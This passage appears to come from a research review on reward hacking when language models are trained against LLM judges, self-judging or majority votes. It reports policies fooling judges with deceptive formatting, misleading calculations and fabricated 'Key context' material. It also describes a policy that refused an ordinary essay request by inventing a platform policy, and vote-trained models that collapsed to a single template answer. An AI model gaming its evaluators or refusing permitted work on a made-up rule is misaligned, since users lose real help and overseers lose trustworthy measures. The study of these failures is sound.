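The incentive calculation helps reconcile these results with Zhou's. On simple integration, the self-judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones, so its discrimination was about 0.8. The model's initial accuracy was 54%, allowing for badly formatted answers. The last two columns show how much the acceptance rate rises with ten more points of accuracy and with ten more points of persuasion.

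| Setting | Accuracy | Discrimination | Accuracy +10 points | Persuasion +10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, before self-play | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.031 | 0.079 |
| Word problems, after self-play | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.080 |
| Programming, before selection | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.070 |
| Simple integration | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.046 |

The integration task was the only one of these tasks in which the judge gave higher scores to accurate answers, and the only one in which self-grading improved the model.

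These figures describe a judge's errors on the answers that the model currently writes, and they can get worse as the model trains. On Countdown, the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions early in training under all four prompts. Later, under three of the prompts, the model got wrong solutions accepted by using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. It did so even though the judge saw only the text inside the answer tags, a restriction meant to shield it from persuasive commentary. A developer who measured the judge's error rates only at the start would have approved all four prompts.

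Even in the successful integration run, the judge's false-positive rate rose gradually. Some of these false positives were correct solutions that the checking program could not read, so the increase may be partly an artefact. Still, Simonds and colleagues can't rule out a slower version of the same drift.

The successful Countdown run also depended on an outside check. The model supplied the reward in the final run, but Simonds and colleagues had repeatedly revised the judging prompt to reduce false positives, which they could identify only by knowing the correct verdicts. For a task without a checker, a developer would have to tune the prompt on a small set of hand-labelled answers, and good results on that set can be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judging prompt agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time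 on the full set of 54 code repositories.

The most ambitious test was the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals. Qwen 2.5 7B trained on 9,000 machine-generated variants of integration problems and judged its own solutions. It scored 43%, an improvement of 8% over the base model, while GPT-4o scored 42%. The exam has only 20 problems, so the lead over GPT-4o is a fifth of a problem, and the improvement over the base model is fewer than two problems if the 8% means percentage points. The model then stopped improving, which Simonds and colleagues attribute to the frozen judge.

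Their explanation for the gains is that checking a solution is easier than finding it. This is clearly true of Countdown and usually true of integration, where the judge can differentiate the answer and compare the result with the original function. The advantage is smaller on other tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a comparison by Bandyopadhyay in which models were worse at evaluating their own answers than at producing them on three of four question-answering benchmarks. It also cites evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder for a judge to detect, so a self-judge has to improve along with the policy to keep its error rate constant.

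The evidence is mixed on whether a judge is more lenient towards an answer because the answer is its own. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reviews one experiment in which models were more lenient towards actions that the layout of the conversation presented as their own, but not towards actions they were simply told were theirs. In another, models showed no detectable preference when judging corrected versions of their own drafts. Even without such favouritism, the policy has an incentive to persuade whenever the judge accepts many wrong answers and the policy can learn which ones.

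## Does a stronger or unrelated judge prevent it?

The self-judges in the previous section accepted many wrong answers. A developer can instead use a larger model, a model from another family, or a panel of models that must agree. Each can lower the share of wrong answers that pass, but in the experiments so far, that share rose again once a policy trained against the new judge.

### A larger judge

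Wang varied the judge and kept the rest of the setup fixed. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K word problems. The judges graded without a reference answer and replied only Yes or No. The reward measured how strongly the judge favoured Yes. To make the judges comparable, Wang set each one's acceptance threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

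There were 12 pairings of policy and judge, most with four runs and the rest with two. The table's false-positive rates come from sampled answers to training problems, and its accuracy figures come from 200 test problems. Before training, the smaller policy solved 33% of the test problems and the larger one 61%.

| Judge | Policy | False-positive rate at start | Steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
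|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
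| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

Within each family, the larger judge was more robust. But even the best, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ended up accepting about half of wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%.

No pairing improved the policy's average accuracy across runs by more than 4 points at any checkpoint. Accuracy collapsed under the weak judges. The share of test answers that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. This meets even the strict definition of reward hacking, which the flat accuracy in Zhou did not clearly meet.

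The larger policy gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers, so the judge caused that policy's missing gain. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points in the same test, which Wang could not distinguish from no change, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is weak evidence about the judge's effect.

By the rule from the previous section, ten points of accuracy raise the reward more than ten points of persuasion only if the judge's discrimination exceeds the policy's error rate. In Wang's figures, only the larger policy with the 7B judge met this condition at the start. The judge's discrimination was 0.58, and about half of the policy's sampled answers were wrong. The policy's test accuracy stayed at 61%, so meeting the condition may have kept it from getting worse but didn't improve it. The rule applies only roughly here because it assumes a yes-or-no reward and Wang's was graded.

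The training logs looked more encouraging than the test results. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose, sometimes by more than 20 points. Wang checked four of these pairings on the test problems. For the larger policy with the 3B Qwen judge, accuracy after 50 steps was up 23 points when the model sampled its words at random. When it always chose the most likely next word, accuracy was up only 3.5 points, which is within the noise. The model had mostly become more consistent at giving the answers it already favoured. This also happened when Wang rewarded correct answers, so it isn't a sign of hacking. But a developer who tracks only sampled accuracy would mistake it for learning.

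The errors that the judges missed were ordinary, like the sum 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 in the drawing problem described earlier. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the first mistake was most often a wrong plan (127 answers), followed by an arithmetic slip (54) and a misread number (28). Arithmetic slips were about as common under the 7B Qwen judge as under the 1.5B one, so the policies don't seem to have specialised in sums that a weak judge can't do. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected, so answer length, which revealed the hacking in Zhou's Gemma runs, would not have helped detect it here.

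### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

There are two explanations of why some judges resist hacking longer than others. The first is that resistance depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Wang finds this view in work by Kenton and colleagues (2026), who report that judge hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy, and in a model of oversight by Engels and colleagues (2025). The second is that resistance depends only on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the first explanation is correct, a developer needs a stronger judge every time the policy improves.

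Wang measures the judge's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The gap is then

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge has an AUC of 0.844 and an accuracy of 0.33, so its gap is 2.40. The 1.5B policy with the 7B judge has an AUC of 0.873 and an accuracy of 0.61, so its gap is 1.49. If the gap determined how long a pairing resists reward hacking, the first pairing should resist it for at least as long as the second.

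To compare the pairings, Wang tracks how much of the judge's remaining resistance has gone:

h = (false-positive rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

The first pairing reached h = 0.3 after about 17 steps, and the second after about 45. A second comparison, also chosen in advance, had the same result. The 0.5B policy with the 1.5B judge had the larger gap but reached h = 0.3 in 14 steps, compared with 22 or 23 for the 1.5B policy with the 3B judge.

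These comparisons count against the gap explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to establish which of the two explanations is right. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's logit(AUC) minus one of two constants, so the two explanations make similar predictions for most pairings. Across all 12, the final value of h had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap. The 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Neither AUC nor the gap was detectably correlated with the speed of hacking. Several pairings also share a judge or a policy, so together they provide less information than 12 separate experiments would.

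The larger omission is that Wang hardly tested a judge weaker than the policy it graded, which is the case Kenton and colleagues warn about. The only smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the test problems itself, about as many as the policy did, and came from a different model generation.

Parameter count is a poor guide to judge quality. With the 0.5B policy, h ended at 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, although all three judges have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 7B OLMo judge did no better than the 3B Qwen judge. AUC can be measured before training, and ranking three new judges by AUC gave the correct order of their final h, though a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

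### A judge that reasons before it scores

Wang's judges had to answer in one word, so they couldn't work through a sum before answering. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that score immediately with judges that reason first. The tasks were general requests, most without an answer key, so a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict these scores. Some learned to output only the score, while others also learned to imitate the larger model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the small judges.

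With judges that did not reason, the gold-standard score followed the familiar over-optimisation curve, rising and then falling, at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the score generally peaked higher and fell later.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. By that measure alone, the reasoning judges appeared to prevent reward hacking.

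The researchers then read about 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The model had stopped doing what users asked. When one prompt requested an essay of at least 350 words about habits worth changing, the model refused, citing a platform policy, and wrote a line that appeared to end its response. Below that line, it wrote that the refusal was correct, then made up a policy prohibiting this kind of essay. It used the same strategy consistently across the answers they read.

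The judge that the training judges had learned from gave these refusals high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. The refusals also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies scored lower on this benchmark.

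The rising gold-standard score therefore measured deception at least as much as quality. This is probably because the reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's way of judging more closely, so responses that exploited them also exploited gpt-oss-120b. A further comparison supports this explanation. When the researchers trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to imitate, the policies exploited the small judges but no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b.

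A conventional test of the judges would not have predicted these results. On fixed answers, a 14B judge without reasoning, given written rubrics, scored 89.7 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, and the 8B reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet the gold-standard score fell during training against the 14B judge and rose during training against the 8B judge.

### GPT-4o with the correct answer in view

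*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident during another project that involved a much stronger judge with access to the correct answer. The paper covers 16 training runs, which combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. Su also tracked the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training.

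For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked roughly 5% of the SimpleQA answers as correct. Within a few hundred more steps, this rose to about 95%. No similar jump occurred in the other 15 runs.

Su then checked 150 answers from the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of them, well below the peak on the training curve, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. Before training, GPT-4o accepted 5.3% of the model's answers, and 8.0% contained the correct answer. The model had learned to use headers, bullet points and bold text, and to add sections titled "Key context" filled with made-up material. Random variation in the judging can't explain the gap between acceptance and correctness, because GPT-4o accepted between 32% and 34% of the same answers each time Su repeated the grading.

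Su also asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from other runs without changing their content. The acceptance rate on SimpleQA rose by 11 to 12 points, so the preference for structure affected ordinary answers too. But GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers, since it knows more facts than a 4-billion-parameter model, and Su doesn't report whether the reformatted answers contained the correct answer more often than before.

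The judging prompt may have been as much the cause as the judge. The original prompt was long and full of examples and special cases. Su replaced it with five lines asking whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem in many runs since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt fixed such a rare failure. If one run in 16 goes wrong, a developer would see 16 clean runs in a row about 36% of the time.

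### A judge from another family

An unrelated judge should help if a policy's tricks work only on the model it trained against. Zhou tested this by taking the answers that Qwen3-4B had learned to write for its own approval and showing them to judges not used in the training. The table shows each judge's discrimination and the share of wrong answers it accepted, before and after the policy's self-play. All figures come from whichever of the three runs had the smallest effect on the panel.

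| Judge | False-positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 0.651 → 0.906 | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 → 0.833 | 0.360 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 0.438 → 0.552 | 0.311 → 0.086 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the self-play, although the policy had received scores only from the first. The Llama judge's false-positive rate rose least, but the two columns imply that its acceptance of right answers fell from 75% to 65%, so by the end it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma judge accepted more wrong answers than the policy's own judge did, both before and after the self-play.

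The best evidence that the answers themselves had changed comes from the runs with a Gemma policy, only some of which had inflated scores. Zhou had Qwen3-4B judge the answers from three of these runs. Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate rose from 0.35 to 0.62 and 0.64 in the two runs with inflated scores, and fell slightly, to 0.31, in the run without them.

Wang's results suggest that transfer depends on the judge the policy learned from. He showed Llama-3.2-3B the wrong answers that the Qwen2.5 judges had accepted and computed h, which compares how often Llama accepted them with how often it accepted wrong answers from before training. For answers accepted by the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, h was 0.05 with one policy and −0.18 with the other, so Llama accepted them only slightly more often than the earlier errors in the first case and less often in the second. For answers accepted by the 3B and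 7B judges, h was between 0.07 and 0.36. Errors that a good judge accepts may simply be more plausible, though Wang's figures for the 7B judge include some correct answers that the checking program misread.

An outside judge can also supply the reward directly. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy against the Llama judge, the gap between the judge's scores and the true scores ended at about 0.40, compared with 0.61 when the policy judged itself. Using a judge from a different family thus removed about a third of the overestimate. But in Wang's experiment, the judge that best resisted reward hacking came from the same family as the policies. Llama and OLMo judges of similar size did worse, so a judge's skill at the task mattered more than whether it was unrelated to the policy.

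A policy can also adapt to an unfamiliar judge's preferences. Wang's policies had learned to put the final number after a row of hash signs. Under the 3B Llama judge, some dropped this format and began to write "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's own answers.

Even with an unrelated judge, the wording of the instructions can matter more than the judge's origin. In Zhou's programming experiment, Llama-3.1-8B judged each problem's 16 programs twice, once with a strict prompt and once with a lenient one. Its acceptance rate for the selected programs was about 11 percentage points below their true success rate with the strict prompt and 72 points above it with the lenient prompt.

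### Several judges together

Zhou's panel, in the last row of the table, accepts an answer only if all three judges do. It passed 43.8% of wrong answers before the self-play and 55.2% afterwards, when it was barely stricter than its Llama member alone. Over three runs, the figure after self-play averaged 65.1%.

If the three judges made their errors independently, the panel's false-positive rate would be the product of theirs. Before the self-play, that product is

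0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764 ≈ 0.24

so the panel already passed nearly twice as many wrong answers as independent judges would have. Afterwards the product is 0.47, much closer to the actual 0.55. The judges thus shared many errors from the start, and most of what the self-play added was a higher error rate for each judge separately. A panel has no protection against that second change if one kind of answer raises all the rates at once.

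Zhou then made the three-judge panel's unanimous verdict the reward. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy stayed the same. Training also raised the share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge outside the panel, from 56% to 85%.

A different voting rule would not avoid this, at least under Zhou's assumptions. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges agree on how plausible each answer looks. Then under any rule where an extra Yes never turns acceptance into rejection, such as a majority or unanimous vote, more plausible errors pass at least as often as less plausible ones. If every judge is almost certain to accept an error, the panel is too. The argument fails if one judge can reject plausible errors in a way the others can't, for instance by working out the answer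 itself.

### Why averaging leaves shared errors

Some panels average scores instead of counting votes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what this can and can't remove. Write judge j's error on an answer as c + u_j, where c is an error common to all judges and u_j is its own. If these parts are independent, the error of the average over J judges has variance

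Var(c) + Var(u) / J

More judges shrink the second term and leave the first alone. If every judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the same quantity is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

This makes J judges worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.42, three judges are worth 1.6, ten are worth 2.1, and no number of judges can be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.4.

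Selection makes the remaining error more costly, because a policy or a best-of-n procedure favours exactly those answers whose error happens to be large and positive. If extreme errors are about as rare as under a bell curve, Afrin and Shihab show that the average overstatement of the best of K answers is at most

√(2 × v × ln K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. This leaves out any amount by which the panel overrates all answers to a question equally, since that doesn't change which one wins. For K = 16 and σ = 1, the limit is 2.35 for one judge and 1.36 for three independent judges. For three judges with a correlation of 0.42, it is 1.84, so they achieve about half of the reduction that independent judges would.

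Agreement within a panel of judges doesn't show that its score is reliable, though developers often treat it as a sign that it is. The expected disagreement between judges depends only on their individual errors u_j, since the common error c shifts all scores together. If three judges give an answer 8 out of 10, they may be right, or they may all be overrating an answer that deserves 5. No statistic computed from the scores can distinguish these cases, because the scores are identical in both. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality or an additional assumption.

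Panels still do some good. In one test on GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and panels chose among them. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overstatement. None of the five more elaborate rules tested for combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average. This is a narrow test, because the small model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt.

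### How often frontier judges err together

Stronger judges make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested six frontier models: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini. Each model picked the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, and the researchers compared these choices with the benchmark's labels.

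Errors by judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the three Gemini models, so adding a second provider added almost no independence. The correlation among GPT, Claude and Grok was higher, at 0.56, although each was right on more than 90% of pairs. By the formula above, these three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Errors by five smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.20.

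Some of the correlation among frontier judges may come from errors in the benchmark's labels rather than from the judges. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as making the same mistake. Suppose three judges each disagree with the labels on 8% of pairs, and 3% of the labels are wrong. If the judges answer all the mislabeled pairs correctly and make their other errors independently, the measured correlation is still about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation in a panel of open models. But those judges already disagree with more than a third of the labels, so a few wrong labels matter less.

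Judges of different strength were the least correlated, with an average correlation of 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open model. On RewardBench, the six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding the five open models raised this to 3.8. The small models' votes were independent but often wrong, so the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, better than the six frontier models (90.0%) but worse than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three. All of these figures come from fixed pairs of answers. Hossain and colleagues did not train a policy against the mixed panel, so it is unknown whether the judges' errors would stay independent during such training.

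## When does rewarding agreement among a model's own answers work?

Judges can share errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. Majority-vote training relies on agreement even more, because it uses no judge. The model answers each question several times, and a program extracts the final answers. Samples that give the most common answer score 1, and the rest score 0. The program ignores the reasoning, so headers, self-praise and invented context earn no credit. The model can raise its score only by giving the same answer more often.

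### What the vote rewards

Suppose the policy answers one question 16 times. Nine samples share a wrong answer, five are right, and the last two give other wrong answers. The table compares the GRPO advantages under the vote with those under an answer key.

| Samples | Advantage, vote | Advantage, answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with the shared wrong answer | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| Five with the right answer | −1.13 | +1.48 |
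| Two with other wrong answers | −1.13 | −0.67 |

The vote makes the right answer less probable, even though the model gave it in almost a third of its attempts. On this question, the vote marks every right answer as wrong and nine of the eleven wrong answers as right, so its discrimination is −0.82. The vote and the answer key would have given identical scores if the nine matching answers had been right, so all of the vote's errors come from questions on which the most common answer is wrong.

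The average score on a question is the share of samples in the largest group, here 9/16, or 0.56. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all 16 samples agree. A model that solves every question gets this maximum, and so does a model that answers "7" to every question. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward no longer changes the model that always answers "7".

A model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question, but training won't necessarily lead it to do so. A language model starts out giving different answers to different questions, and the vote initially rewards many correct answers.

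### Early gains, then one answer for everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed both the benefit and the failure of rewarding agreement. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics, and took 32 samples per question for the vote. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each sample's score with the average of the others. They ran the experiment on three sets of problems and measured accuracy on three separate competition tests.

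Vote training roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy at its peak, whichever problem set it used. On the MATH set (12,000 problems) and on 919 older AIME competition problems, peak accuracy matched that of training with the true answers, within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance with true answers, and then fell sharply.

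As accuracy fell, the vote score and the KL divergence from the starting model suddenly jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a string of unrelated tokens followed by the number 1 in a box. The runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001, which didn't prevent the jump.

The same method also collapsed on MATH, but only after more than two passes through the data. On DAPO, the peak came within the first pass, since 600 steps of 16 problems cover only 9,600 problems. The model therefore learned to ignore problems without having to see them repeatedly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, showed a similar pattern. It trained stably on MATH, had mixed results on AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO.

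A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems it gets wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using a vote among 16 samples to determine the reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, when asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because the other samples also gave 0.

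Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, found a similar case in which a vote-trained model calculated that 109 + 33 = 142 and then gave 0 as the answer. In these examples, training changed the final line and left much of the reasoning intact, which fits a reward based on a vote that counts only the final line. But the reasoning can also deteriorate, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' run, where the model produced random tokens.

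How well voting works depends strongly on the model. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only the maths-specialised Qwen models improved reliably. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its vote score rose. These differences help explain why *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that training on votes worked almost as well as training on an answer key, but *Phantom Gains* found small and inconsistent effects.

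### Why wrong votes can cancel out

A wrong vote gives a harmful training signal on its own question, as the example with 16 samples shows. But each training update follows the sum of the gradients from all questions in a batch. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this explains why voting can work even when many votes are wrong.

Each question contributes a gradient, which has a direction in the model's weights and a size. A wrong vote adds an error to that gradient. One question might push the model towards 31 instead of 41, and another towards 12 instead of 15. The weight changes that make these two mistakes more likely have little in common, so the errors are nearly at right angles and their sum grows slowly, as in the earlier example with 256 questions. The gradients for right answers share a small component, perhaps because careful algebra helps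 on many questions. In a large enough batch, the sum of these shared components is larger than the sum of the errors.

Let R be the size of the part of the vote's update that points away from the true-answer update, divided by the size of the true-answer update. Wilson and colleagues derive

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of those questions whose majority answer is wrong. s_e is the typical size of the error on one such question, counting only the part that points away from the true-answer update, and s_g is the typical size of a true-answer gradient. ρ_e measures how closely the errors on different questions align with each other, and ρ_g measures the same for the true-answer gradients. Both are near 0 when the directions are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

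The table applies the formula to a case where 30% of votes are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02. It gives R for errors that point in unrelated directions and for errors with a slight common direction.

| Questions per batch | R if ρ_e = 0 | R if ρ_e = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

R approaches zero as the batch grows if the errors are unrelated, even though 30% of the votes remain wrong. With aligned errors, R can't fall below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), which is 0.42 here, because a larger batch can't remove an error that most questions share.

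### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing gradients for the same samples with rewards from the vote and with rewards from an answer key. They compared the gradients' directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Most of a question's gradient is specific to that question, so even two answer-key gradients from different questions have a cosine below 1. The fair comparison is therefore between the second and third columns below. The last column corrects for the noise from using a limited number of questions.

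| Model | Two true-answer updates | Vote and true-answer update | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The corrected value is the third column divided by the geometric mean of two agreements, one among true-answer updates and one among vote updates. Sampling error can push it above 1. It was 1 within the margin of error on all five models, but the margins for the Llama models are wide enough to allow a true cosine of about 0.92 to 0.94.

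The alignment of the errors also fits the explanation. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment among true-answer gradients was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 on questions where it was wrong. The alignment among the vote's errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. As a result, the vote's update increased the expected true reward on 82% of the questions where the vote was wrong.

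The best test of the idea compares two kinds of label error. Wilson and colleagues started with the true scores of answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then marked some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. They chose these flips at random in one version, while in the other they applied the same rule to every question, flipping the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones.

| Share of scores flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, length rule |
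|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips left the direction of the update unchanged. The same number of errors under the length rule turned the update away from the true-answer direction, because every flip rewarded short answers. The majority vote gave the wrong score to 7.5% of these answers and had a corrected cosine of 0.997.

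A short calculation shows why random flips are harmless. If each score flips with probability ε, a right answer scores 1 − ε on average and a wrong one scores ε. The difference between them falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε, and subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε that both include. At ε = 0.3, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its original size.

Longer training runs partly support this account. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer, much as a wrong vote would. With up to 30% of labels replaced, most models still did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science. But Llama got worse on mathematics, and Qwen on graph problems, once half the labels were wrong. Models can therefore often tolerate errors specific to each question, but how many depends on the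 model and the task.

### The match holds step by step

A single update in the right direction doesn't guarantee a good result from a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, once with votes and once with true answers, using the same questions at every step. After 20 steps, accuracy on single answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 held-out problems, had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. But the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, and to 84.5% with true answers.

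Voting therefore gave about 90% of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in majority answers. It mostly made the model give its favoured answer more often. But of the 66 hardest-level problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 training steps, nearly three times as many as redrawing the samples would produce by chance. The model didn't train on these problems, so it must have learned something useful from others.

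The errors at successive steps also tended slightly toward the same direction. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true-answer gradients. Over the nine steps measured, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The gap between vote score and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 during vote training and hardly changed during training with true answers.

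These runs lasted only 52 weight updates (26 steps of two updates each). Shafayat and colleagues' model, trained at the same learning rate, received at least 400 updates before its accuracy peaked. The results show that voting can work early in training, but they don't cover the period in which it collapsed in other experiments. They also come from a Qwen model, and Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

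### Why a template answer doesn't cancel

The collapse is consistent with errors cancelling if it begins when errors stop being specific to each question. Putting 31 in the box for one question raises the score only on that question, but a template answer, such as putting 1 in the box whatever the question, is an error shared by all questions and can raise the score on thousands of them. In the formula, ρ_e is then well above zero, and a larger batch no longer helps.

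This is an inference from two sets of experiments. Shafayat and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward for consistency but didn't measure the alignment of errors. Wilson and colleagues didn't train until collapse, though they predict that voting should fail when errors recur across questions.

Hard questions are a likely starting point. Suppose that on one of them the template appears in three of 16 samples, the right answer in two, and 11 other answers once each. The template wins the vote, so under GRPO each of its samples gets an advantage of +2.08, while each right answer gets −0.48. The total positive advantage is 6.2, not far below the 7.9 in the example with nine matching answers. A vote won with three samples therefore moves the weights almost as much as one won with nine, although it is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

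Majority voting penalizes the template on easy questions. If 14 of 16 samples are right and one gives the template, that one gets an advantage of −2.65. But this penalty applies only when the template appears on an easy question, which is rare at first. As the template spreads, it wins the vote on more of the hard questions, and the errors there become more alike. Once it also wins on easy questions, the vote no longer penalizes it on any question. This would explain why the collapse is sudden, and it resembles the condition that Moya and colleagues derived, under which a shortcut can fade while rare but reinforce itself once common.

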